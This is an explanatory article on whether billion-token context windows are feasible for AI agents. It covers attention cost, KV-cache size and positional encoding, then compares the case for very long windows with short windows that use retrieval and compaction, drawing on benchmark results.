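# Context windows of a billion tokens: feasibility, uses for AI agents and technical obstacles

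## Context windows, attention and the size of a billion tokens

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Its context window is the most material it can accept at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window holds the question, any accompanying documents, the conversation so far and the answer as it grows. In late 2026 the leading models accept about a million tokens, more than enough for *War and Peace*, and researchers have begun to discuss windows of a billion or more.

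Most of the interest in billion-token windows comes from their possible use in AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task by itself, calling tools and reading the results. An agent's history grows with every step, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover about half an hour of work at a computer. Once the window is full, some of that history has to be removed. A billion tokens could hold months of such work without removing any. However, nobody sells a window close to that size, and it is unclear whether a model would use one well.

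### Tokens and the window

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that a token can be a single character like "z" or a whole word like "cat", and that long words are split into several tokens. Google estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use about 1.33 tokens per English word, which puts *War and Peace* at roughly 753,000 tokens. These ratios are averages, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that two documents with the same word count can take up different amounts of the window, depending on the tokenizer. Images, sound and video are also converted into tokens.

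The window has to hold the output as well as the input. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 of input and at most 128,000 of output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text from which the model learned in training. The comparison is fair, provided it is not taken to mean that the window's contents last. When a request is too long, some systems refuse it and others drop the oldest tokens without notice, and Raschka warns that these may include the instructions.

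### What a billion tokens holds

Epoch AI provides three useful conversion rates, and Google's *Long context* provides a fourth, equating a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line (4 million characters, at four to a token). The other figures are calculated from these rates by division.

| Material | Tokens | A million tokens | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | 100,000 a copy | 10 copies | 10,000 copies |
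| A person's reading and inner speech | 100,000 a day | 10 days | 10,000 days, about 27 years |
| Screen recording | 500 a second | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | 2,000,000 seconds, about 23 days |
| Computer code | 20 a line | 50,000 lines | 50 million lines |

The figure of 100,000 tokens for a person's day is a rough estimate. Epoch AI assumes 30,000 tokens of reading, or about three research papers, plus six hours of thinking at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens, and Epoch AI rounds the total of 90,000 up to 100,000. Since this describes a working day, it is also reasonable to count 250 days a year, in which case a billion tokens lasts 40 years, about the length of a career.

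A billion tokens could hold a whole working life in words, but images use up the space far faster. The 500 tokens a second come from two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, and Epoch AI concedes that a screen full of text may need more. At 500 tokens a second, a billion tokens would hold 23 days of continuous recording, or about 69 eight-hour working days, which is a little over three months.

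### One token in an attention layer

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, and an attention step, the only place where information moves from one token to another. Windows of a billion tokens are hard to build because attention takes so many computing resources on long inputs.

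We can treat each word in the unfinished sentence "The cat slept because it" as one token. The attention step multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers learned in training, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label that the request has to match, and the value is the content that the token passes on when its key matches a query.

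For the token "it", the layer compares the query of "it" with the key of every token up to and including "it", by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key of "cat" is (2, 1, 3, 1), the score is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×3 + 1×1 = 6. (The numbers are only an illustration, and attention in real models is seldom this easy to interpret.) The layer then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, here √4 = 2, because vectors with more entries would otherwise produce larger scores. If the five tokens score 0, 6, 2, 0 and 2, the results are 0, 3, 1, 0 and 1.

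An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 2.7, which sum to 27.5. "Cat" gets 73% of the weight, "slept" and "it" get about 10% each, and the other two words get less than 4% each. The layer mixes the five value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the vector of "it", which now contains some information about a cat. A real layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own set of three tables, called a "head", and a large model has dozens of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token, perhaps "was".

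Because the weights must add up to 1, each extra token takes weight from the others. A token with a score of 0 still adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so a billion of them add a billion. For "cat" to keep half the weight, its score would have to be about 20.7 (the natural logarithm of a billion), compared with 13.8 for a million tokens. That increase is modest, but in practice irrelevant tokens don't all score 0. A few near-matches with high scores probably do more harm than all the tokens that score 0, and longer texts will contain more near-matches.

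### Reading, writing and the KV cache

Comparing every token with every earlier one in this way is called dense attention, and its cost is easy to count. In the first phase of a call, prefill, the model reads the input. The first token has one key to meet, the second has two and the Nth has N, so that each head in each layer makes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2} \approx \frac{N^2}{2}$$

comparisons. For a million tokens that is 500 billion. For a billion tokens it is 5×10¹⁷, a million times as many for a thousand times the text. Raschka adds a qualification: going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens quadruples the comparisons but not the whole bill, since the feed-forward step grows only in proportion to the length. That is some comfort at 8,000 tokens and very little at a billion, where the quadratic part swamps everything else. Better software doesn't change the count either. FlashAttention,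 a widely used method that avoids storing the full table of scores, makes the comparisons faster and leaves their number as it was.

In the second phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. No token attends to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new one arrives. The model can therefore keep them in memory, in the KV (key-value) cache, and compute a query, key and value for the newest token only. The model must still compare that query with every key in the cache, so the attention work for each new token is proportional to N. After a billion tokens of input, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 10¹² comparisons per head and layer, twice as many as reading a million-token prompt from scratch. An agent that gathers a billion tokens over several months makes the same 5×10¹⁷ comparisons as one that reads them all at once.

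Measured costs rise more slowly than the number of comparisons. Belcak and colleagues served three open-weight models on rented chips and calculated the price of an output token. When the window grew 16-fold, from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, the price rose by a factor of 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. One would expect a less than proportional rise if part of the work on each token doesn't depend on N. That part matters less as N grows, so the price is unlikely to keep rising this slowly all the way to a billion tokens.

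The cache itself also takes up room. For a single conversation, Raschka's formula for its size in bytes comes to

$$2 \cdot L \cdot T \cdot H_{KV} \cdot d_h \cdot b$$

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, H_KV the number of heads that store their own keys and values, d_h the length of each key or value vector and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because both keys and values need storing. Take a model with 60 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number. Each token then occupies 245,760 bytes, a million tokens about 246 gigabytes and a billion tokens about 246 terabytes, for one user. The cache of one user is of no use to another with a different text, whereas all users can share the model's weights (the numbers that it learned in training).

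In January 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two small models with million-token windows. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *20 posts tagged “long-context”* that, at full length, the smaller model needs at least 120 gigabytes of memory and the larger at least 320. The smaller model's roughly 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so nearly all the rest is used to handle the long input.

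### Positions, and the several lengths of one model

Attention as described so far ignores word order, so "it" would receive the same mixture if the earlier words were shuffled. Most models mark positions with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, because that distance sets the difference between their angles. The rotation can be calculated for any position, including the billionth token. But a model trained only on texts of up to 128,000 tokens has had no training on distances of 500,000. Raschka cautions that RoPE does not guarantee good results at new lengths without suitable training or rescaling.

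Raschka distinguishes the configured maximum, which the software accepts and the developer advertises, from the lengths that occurred in training and from the effective context length, the range over which the model reliably finds and uses information for a particular task. The program that runs a model can also set a limit below the configured maximum. When Willison gave one of Alibaba's million-token models 63,014 tokens of code and asked for a description, it described only the last file, because the program running it on his computer had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had dropped everything else.

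Effective length is harder to determine because it depends on the task. Google reports better than 99% accuracy when a model has to find one fact in a long text, but says in the same guide that accuracy is lower when there are several. Effective length can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In December 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 27% on a test of finding a single sentence deep in a long document. Anthropic raised the score to 98% by starting the model's reply with a phrase that introduced the most relevant sentence. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, complained in January 2025 that every model he tried became confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. That was one developer's experience with models now long out of date, but the gap he described between how many tokens a model accepts and how many it handles well is the reason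 to distinguish the two numbers.

### Window sizes in late 2026

Advertised context windows have converged on about a million tokens. Google gives an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. OpenAI's *Compare models* showed two models in December 2026, both with the same 1,050,000-token window as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gives a figure of a million tokens in *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Opus 5.5*, and the independent tracker LLM Reference gives the same figure for the newer Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*. One commercial model, SubQ Savant, accepts four million.

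Gemini 4 has the same input limit, 1,048,576 tokens, that Willison recorded for Gemini 1.5 Pro in March 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic caught up in 2025 but did not move ahead. Epoch AI, writing when Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, a pace that would take a million tokens to nearly a billion in two years (30 × 30 = 900). Longer windows did exist. Microsoft researchers timed a system called LongNet on a billion tokens in 2023. Google tested Gemini 1.5 on 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, held that version back because of the cost. Meta claimed 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. The million-token plateau looks more like a commercial choice than a technical limit, though the quadratic growth in computation with input length presumably has a lot to do with that choice.

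Researchers hold three main views on what to do next. Epoch AI argues for much longer windows, so that a model could keep months of its own work in context and learn from it. Belcak and colleagues would keep the window short, at roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, leave the source material in files and regularly replace the agent's history with a summary, a practice called compaction. Other researchers want to store experience in the model itself by updating its weights or a fixed-size memory as it works.

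## The case for a billion-token window

The case for much longer context windows starts from language models' inability to learn on the job as people do. A new employee is often not much use for the first few months and then improves with experience. A model's weights normally stop changing when its developer releases it, so it starts every new conversation with the same abilities. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skill after release. Some of them count only changes to the weights, but Epoch AI's definition also allows for learning through the context window.

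Models already learn from what is in the window. After reading a few solved examples, a model can often solve a similar problem in the same way, with no change to its weights. An agent's experience of a job consists of instructions, files, commands, results and corrections, all of which a program can record as tokens. A window long enough to hold months of that record would therefore let a released model gain experience without retraining. Epoch AI notes that Aman Sanger, a founder of the coding company Cursor, and Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, had both raised the idea before.

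The best-known advocate of very long context windows is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2025 the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz asked him about the lack of continual learning. Amodei replied, in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), that there was "no reason we can't make the context length 100 million words today". He saw the obstacle as "inference support", the hardware and software for running a trained model, rather than machine learning. He expected such a window to fill many, though not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning. He also thought that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, since ten million Nobel laureates who couldn't read a new textbook would still make many discoveries in biology.

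Amodei repeated the claim in February 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that developers have to train models at longer lengths and then learn to serve them, and that both are engineering problems Anthropic was working on. When Patel objected that users see models get worse as the context grows, Amodei suggested that this may happen when a developer trains a model at short lengths and sells it at long ones. He gave no measurements. He presumably knows of some that Anthropic doesn't publish, but he also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells long-context models. Ten months later, Anthropic's models still stop at a million tokens, so the engineering has not been quick.

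### How much experience has to fit

The context length an agent needs depends on what it records, because images fill a window much faster than text. At Epoch AI's rates, 10 million tokens of screenshots cover around six hours of computer use and 10 billion cover eight months, while a whole year of reading and inner speech comes to about 35 million. Epoch AI suggests that some 40 million tokens of text might be enough for several months of work experience. A billion tokens is 25 times that, so if text is enough, the argument supports a window much smaller than a billion tokens.

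Amodei said that a person hears roughly 100 million words in a lifetime, or about 133 million tokens. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, considers that too low. He writes that people speak about 15,000 words a day, or some 400 million over a lifetime, and presumably hear about as many. Those 800 million words come to more than a billion tokens, before counting any reading or images. But an agent learning a job needs only the experience of that job, because its general education is already in its weights.

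In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive described his ideal as a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context that would never be retrained. Its window would hold every conversation, book and email of a person's life, along with everything the person had looked at. A company would do the same with its data. "We can't get there today," he added. At Epoch AI's rate of 500 tokens a second, a trillion tokens would hold about 63 years of continuous recording.

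### A software agent after six months

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its payments software and keeps everything the agent reads and writes over six months, or 125 working days. The quantities below are invented to give a rough idea of the size of that record.

| Record | Assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 500,000 lines, 20 tokens a line | 10 million |
| Commands, test results and the agent's reasoning | 2 million tokens a day | 250 million |
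| Proposed changes with their reviews | 1,000 changes, 5,000 tokens each | 5 million |
| Tickets, messages and documents | 40,000 tokens a day | 5 million |
| Total in text | | 270 million |
| Screen recording, if the company wants it | 8 hours a day, 500 tokens a second | 1.8 billion |

The text would fit in a billion-token window nearly four times over, and the screen recording would not fit at all.

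In the second month, say, the agent tries to speed up a nightly report by storing exchange rates instead of fetching them again. The tests pass, but a reviewer rejects the change and mentions in passing that one bank revises its rates after midnight. With today's windows, the agent would have to compact its history many times over the six months, and a summary might record only that it tried storing the rates and gave up, leaving out the reviewer's remark. In the sixth month, customers complain that some refunds are a few cents off. An agent with the whole record in its window could connect the complaints with the remark.

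Cursor trains its own coding model to summarize its history, but acknowledges that compaction can make a model forget critical information during long tasks. Better summaries would only partly solve this, because whoever writes a summary in the second month has to guess what will matter in the sixth. A model with the full record can select what is relevant once the question comes up. The agent could also keep the log in a file and search it. Searching for "rates" would be enough for this particular bug, but the agent would first have to identify the rates as a possible cause.

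Some of what the agent could learn isn't in any single passage. A reviewer may have sent back forty changes with different comments, which together may show that she dislikes clever code in anything that moves money. If she never wrote that rule down, a search can't find it. A test that fails at random once in fifty runs looks like a real failure unless the agent has seen the other forty-nine. The agent could also compare its time estimates for past tasks with how long they took. These gains depend on the model combining evidence from many places, which is harder than finding one sentence.

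If the company ran a thousand such agents, each would have its own six months in view but nothing the others had learned. Pooling their text records would take 270 billion tokens. Training avoids this problem because a developer can use the work of every copy to update one set of weights.

### What models learn from their windows

There is good evidence that models learn from their windows. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact task before. Karpathy discussed a possible mechanism with Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described research in which a model reads pairs of numbers that lie on a line and then predicts the second number of a new pair. The researchers found something in the model's weights resembling gradient descent,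 the step-by-step error correction that developers use to train models. Karpathy thinks it possible that models run a small version of this process as they read, but he says that nobody really knows.

Like Anthropic, Karpathy compares the window to working memory, and he likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model asked about a book from memory gives a roughly correct answer, and it does much better with the chapter in its window. Patel offered figures for the same contrast. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. Its KV cache grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the window, about 35 million times as much. That ratio exaggerates the window's advantage, because the model computes the cache from the text, and the cache can't hold more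 information about the text than the text itself contains. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, which is still about 240 times what the weights hold per token.

A model won't necessarily act on information in its context window. When Karpathy built nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from start to finish, he wrote his own routine for synchronizing eight processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard tool, which he had left out on purpose. He attributed this to their memory of how people usually write such code. Those models were from 2025, and newer ones are much better programmers, but an agent in a new job will often need to follow local practice where it differs from the usual one.

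Epoch AI itself reports that models can go wrong well before the window is full. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business, some models went off track and lost large sums. In long conversations, a model may also keep returning to its earlier mistakes until users give up and open a new chat. This complicates the argument that failed attempts are among the most valuable things to keep.

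One reply is that models are getting better at this. The essay *When Memories Get Good*, on the forum LessWrong, describes earlier models that brought up stored notes when they weren't relevant. One recent model, Kimi K2.5, still mentioned an irrelevant note about apples every time, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that better memory notes and better use of long windows will together make a simple form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. That seems plausible for notes, but a log of 270 million tokens contains far more irrelevant material than a page of notes, so ignoring one irrelevant note is weak evidence that a model can cope with such a log.

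### Tacit skill

A more basic doubt concerns tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Patel gives the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences. He has tried using language models to pick the best clips from a transcript, and rates the results at perhaps seven out of ten. He complains that he can't help the models improve over time, as he could an employee.

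Amodei replied that a capable agent could get the editor's knowledge from its sources. It could look through the old interviews, the history of edits and the public's reactions, and ask Patel and his staff questions. In programming, he said, a newcomer may need six months to understand a large body of code, while a model does it by reading the code into its context window. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the code gives the model what a person had to learn on the job, the window is enough wherever the material exists in writing.

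The two disagree mostly about how much of a job leaves a written trace. Epoch AI accepts that companies would have to build systems to record far more of their work and give it to the models. An AI agent has an advantage here over a human apprentice because everything it perceives or does passes through the model as tokens, so a full log captures all of it. The log still misses whatever the agent never saw, such as a conversation in the corridor.

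Reading even a perfect record of someone's work may not teach the skill behind it. Karpathy tells people who want to learn from nanochat to rebuild it themselves without copying and pasting, because he thinks people understand only what they can build. The finished code also doesn't show the order in which he wrote it. An agent's log would show the order of its work, including failed attempts, but by Karpathy's standard, reading the log would still teach less than doing the work.

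The difference between reading a record of work and doing the work is smaller for a language model than for a person. An agent that did a task within its window holds the keys and values of every token involved, and a copy of the same model that reads the complete log computes the same keys and values, so it ends up in the same state. But neither the agent nor the copy undergoes the lasting change that practice makes in a human brain. Amodei also concedes that learning in the window is a little weaker than human learning on the job and "a little short term". He and Epoch AI offer no experiment on months of work, so it is still a guess that an agent would turn 1,000 reviewed changes into anything like an experienced programmer's judgment.

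Epoch AI grants that a text summary loses much of this know-how and suggests ways around the problem. One is "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses its idle hours to go over recent work. Our payments agent might spend the night comparing the day's reviews with older ones and writing down what they have in common. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, could teach it to write notes that improve its later work. The agent would then have both the raw log and a digest of it. Another suggestion is to store the know-how as a learned KV cache. Developers would adjust the keys and values directly, rather than computing them from a text, until the model did its task well. The model would then attend to them as if they came from text it had read. This could capture know-how that sentences can't express, but it is a form of training and so less simple than just keeping the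 log.

Karpathy also draws an analogy with sleep but reaches a different conclusion. He says that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that at night the brain distils it into its own weights. Models have no such phase. He would like them to have both very long windows and a small set of weights that changes for each user, because he does not think the window alone is enough.

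### Longer attempts in reinforcement learning

Epoch AI expects long windows to help in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The window limits how long an attempt can be. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice, for example, may take months of forming hypotheses and running experiments. Successes would be rare, so a developer would need many of these long attempts to get even one the model could learn from.

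Increasingly, another model also judges the attempts, which means reading a long piece of work and reasoning at length about whether it is right. Epoch AI considers good verifiers crucial to recent progress and cites the "Universal Verifier" that OpenAI used to improve GPT-5. Models also build practice tasks for other models. For Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as K2.5, the developers had language models generate tools, tasks and transcripts of agents at work. Epoch AI expects better practice tasks to need longer chains of reasoning.

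Karpathy's criticism of reinforcement learning is especially relevant to very long attempts. He explains that if three attempts out of a hundred reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three more likely, including the detours and mistakes. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". In a billion-token attempt, a single reward at the end would give very little information about any one token. As a partial solution, Epoch AI suggests giving rewards during the attempt, for instance for sound intermediate steps. It also acknowledges that experiments lasting weeks would slow research down.

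### The growth trend

In 2025, Epoch AI thought all this might come soon because windows were growing so fast. From a set of 123 models, it took those whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a line to the logarithm of their length. It estimated that windows had grown 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50. The length that models could actually use seemed to be growing even faster. On two tests, one of understanding stories and one of finding the right passage in a conversation, the input length at which the best models still scored 80% had risen more than 250-fold in nine months.

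Epoch AI warns that this second trend is hard to measure precisely, as the individual results show. Llama 4 Scout has the longest advertised window, 10 million tokens, but its score fell to 80% at around 460 tokens. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 877,000 tokens, though this figure is partly extrapolated because the story test stopped at 192,000. In a harder version of the conversation test, with seven similar passages to confuse the model, Gemini scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

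Since then the leading models have stayed at about a million tokens. Epoch AI's data already included a decrease, from two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to one million for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year from a million tokens in June 2025, they would have reached about 160 million by December 2026. Even 10-fold growth would have taken them past 30 million. Epoch AI had said only that its conclusions would follow soon if growth continued at a fraction of the earlier pace. At a tenth of that pace, or three-fold a year, windows would grow from a million tokens to a billion in a little over six years. They would also have reached about five million by now, and SubQ Savant, at four million, is the only product on sale that comes close.

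## The case for short windows with storage outside the model

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, argued in February 2026 that longer windows of the present kind will not get to a billion tokens. (He left Google in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).) In an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said that a million tokens already strains existing methods, because the computation they need grows quadratically with context length. But he also called current contexts "way too short" and would like a model to attend to the whole internet, all the video on YouTube and, with permission, a user's emails, photos and documents. Since dense attention can't do that, he wants systems that give "the illusion" of attending to trillions of tokens.

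Dean bases this idea on Google Search, which did something similar long before language models. It uses methods that need very little computation to pick perhaps 30,000 possibly relevant pages from a giant index, then more sophisticated methods that need more computation to narrow these down to the ten results on the page. Dean imagines a similar chain with a language model at the end. Many small models working in parallel would find some 30,000 documents, containing about 30 million tokens. A somewhat better model would cut these to the 117 that matter (he picked the number for illustration), and the most capable model would then read those. At 1,000 tokens a document, it would read about 117,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context windows of models now on sale.

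The savings come from cutting up the text. If a model reads N tokens in separate pieces of c tokens each, the number of comparisons per head and layer is

$$\frac{N}{c} \cdot \frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{Nc}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to N instead of N². A billion tokens in pieces of 1,000 takes 5×10¹¹ comparisons, the same as a single million-token prompt and a millionth of what dense attention needs for the whole. In exchange, no token can attend to a token in another piece. The case for short windows therefore depends on how often a model needs such direct contact between distant pieces of text, and on whether a program can make up for the lack of it.

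### Retrieval

Retrieval means searching a store outside the model and putting only the useful passages into the window. In a common version, a program first cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred tokens. A small model turns each passage into a vector, giving similar vectors to passages on similar subjects, and the program saves the vectors in an index. When a question comes in, the small model turns it into a vector too, and the program pastes the passages with the closest vectors, say the best 20, into the prompt above the question. The main model then answers as if the user had supplied those passages. An older method, BM25, uses no vectors and ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words.

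Keyword search fails when the question and the answer use different words. Dean recalled that Google eased this problem in 2001 by moving its whole index from disk into the memory of about 1,200 machines. Until then, each extra search term required another disk access on every part of the index, so engineers had to limit the number of terms. Afterwards they could expand a query of three or four words to fifty, for example by adding "cafe" and "bistro" to "restaurant". Language models can go further and recognize that a paragraph is about the right topic even if it shares no words with the query.

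An agent can also search in several rounds, using what it finds in one to decide on the next. Belcak and colleagues gave their agents long documents as text files, along with grep, a standard command that prints every line containing a given word, and a command that reads at most 8,000 characters at a time. In one task, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar about a million characters long. It searched for a word from the sentence, got a line number, and read the 36 lines around it, then looked up more of the surrounding grammar and examples in the same way. The search command scanned the whole file, but only the matching excerpts entered the model's window.

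### Compaction

Retrieval deals with long documents, while compaction deals with an agent's own growing history. In the version that Belcak and colleagues tested, the harness (the program that runs the agent) sets two limits, for example 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. When the conversation reaches 12,000 tokens, the harness tells the agent to stop working and write a recap in the remaining 4,000. For programming tasks, the recap has to cover the objective, the established facts with exact file names and values, the changes made so far, the tests run and their outcomes, the approaches that failed, and the remaining plan, including the very next command. The harness then starts a new conversation containing only the standing instructions, the original task and the recap. The files the agent has changed stay as they are.

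Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries make poor recaps. Models tend to give equal weight to everything in a text and to overemphasize whatever comes up often, even if it no longer matters. The recaps that worked best were briefs for the remaining work. They repeated the task nearly word for word and kept only the facts needed for the rest of the plan. This is easier when the agent works alone. If a person may step in with new requests, the recap also has to keep any facts that might be needed to handle them.

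Some information loss is unavoidable when an agent relies on a short recap of its history. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. Each toss carries one bit of information and a token carries at most 17, so a 4,000-token recap can record at most 68,000 tosses even with a perfect code, and a real model would start losing them far sooner. An agent that has only its recap will eventually get questions about individual tosses wrong.

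Advocates of short windows argue that the harness can save every message to a file, which the agent can search like any other long document. If asked for the result of coin toss 41,507, for example, the agent can look up that line. The argument seems right for coin tosses, because the question gives the location of the answer. The method works less well when nothing in the question points to the right line.

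### Thirteen benchmarks with short windows

Belcak and colleagues tested both methods on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol with 13 benchmarks. In six, the history grows as the agent works, and in seven, the input is long from the start. The table compares accuracy when the window holds the full history or input with accuracy when the window is limited to 16,000 tokens (48,000 for the needle test).

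| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.5, full → short | GPT 5.6 Sol, full → short |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 70.0 → 68.8 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in nine programming languages | 66.3 → 64.3 | 79.3 → 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 47.2 → 48.3 | 87.6 → 85.4 |
| FRAMES | Combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles | 81.0 → 79.6 | 90.2 → 87.1 |
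| τ²-bench | Serve simulated customers | 79.3 → 79.3 | 73.9 → 74.5 |
| BFCLv3 | Use tools over many turns | 62.0 → 61.5 | 39.5 → 39.0 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions on long documents | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | Questions across several reports or papers | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across document sets | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | Find a planted sentence | 60.0 → 100 | 80.0 → 100 |
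| RULER | 13 synthetic search and tracking tasks | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | Recover all 32 planted numbers | 65.1 → 81.2 | 76.6 → 81.2 |
| BABILong | Reason over facts hidden in books | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

On the first six benchmarks, compaction made little difference. Across all 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, Opus scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher with compaction, and GPT between 3.3 lower and 4.4 higher. Each model lost more than two points in at most five combinations.

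The large gains on long inputs are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but some of the needle documents ran to about 500,000 and the RULER texts to 256,000 or 500,000. It can't have read the longest ones whole. On LOONG, Opus also wrote far more per question when it worked with a short window and searched the files, about 4,200 tokens compared with 190 when it got the full text. Some of its nine-point gain may come from that extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and its accuracy hardly changed. Still, it is a strong result for short windows that a model reading a small part of a document does as well as one given all of it.

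In a more extreme experiment, the agent took one action, updated its recap, and started a new conversation for the next action. Opus scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 51.8% on Terminal-Bench, slightly better than with its full history, while GPT scored 2.0 and 3.3 points lower than with its full history. On both benchmarks, the typical task never needed more than 7,000 to 9,000 tokens in the window. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work this way from the start, revising a written state in plain language that carries over to each new conversation.

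Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction cuts costs 2.2- to 8.8-fold on the first six benchmarks, but this assumes that the two commercial models would cost a fifth as much with a 16,000-token window. They extrapolated that discount from the 3.6- to 7-fold rise in serving costs they had measured on open-weight models. Users don't get it today. At list prices, GPT 5.6 Sol cost more with a 16,000-token limit on all six benchmarks, for example $203 instead of $168 on SWE-bench Verified, because starting a new conversation means paying full price for text that the provider would otherwise have charged at a tenth of that price. Opus cost less on four of the six. On long inputs, there were often savings even at list prices. RULER cost $880 when Opus got the full texts and $103 when it searched them.

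Weaker models did worse with short windows. Five open-weight models, compressed to run on a desktop machine, all lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at the 16,000-token limit. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress before the next compaction.

Most of these tasks are also short compared with a billion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, half of Opus's full histories came to less than about 32,000 tokens, and the longest was 200,000. With the 48,000-token limit, the typical task finished without any compaction. FRAMES, where the agent has to combine facts from several articles, was the only benchmark on which both models did worse at every limit. Belcak and colleagues say their results don't rule out tasks that benefit from long contexts.

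### How much of the input an answer needs

We can learn little about long inputs from a test of short windows unless we know how much of the input an answer depends on. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts tasks by how this amount grows with input length.

In some tasks, the answer depends on one or a few facts, however long the text is. The simplest example is finding a planted phrase. A harder one is BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that each require facts from several documents. Zhang and colleagues gave the system 1,000 documents for each question, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens.

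In other tasks, the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. Fifty of these tasks came from a benchmark called OOLONG, whose input is a list of general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?", one to a line, each with a date and a user number. The model may have to decide whether questions about numbers are more common than questions about abstract concepts. The list doesn't label the questions by type, so a keyword search doesn't help, and the model has to interpret every line and count.

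In the third kind, the answer depends on pairs of lines. Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 such tasks over the same data and called the set OOLONG-Pairs. One task is to list every pair of users in which each user has asked at least one question about a place or a number. If 131 users meet such a condition, the answer has 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs.

GPT-5, a 2025 model with a window of 272,000 tokens, was good at finding planted phrases in inputs of any length that fitted. On OOLONG, it scored 44.0% with inputs of about 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 0.1% with inputs of only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. Newer models do better, but these results suggest that the length a model can handle depends heavily on the task, so success on planted phrases is weak evidence of success on the other two kinds of task.

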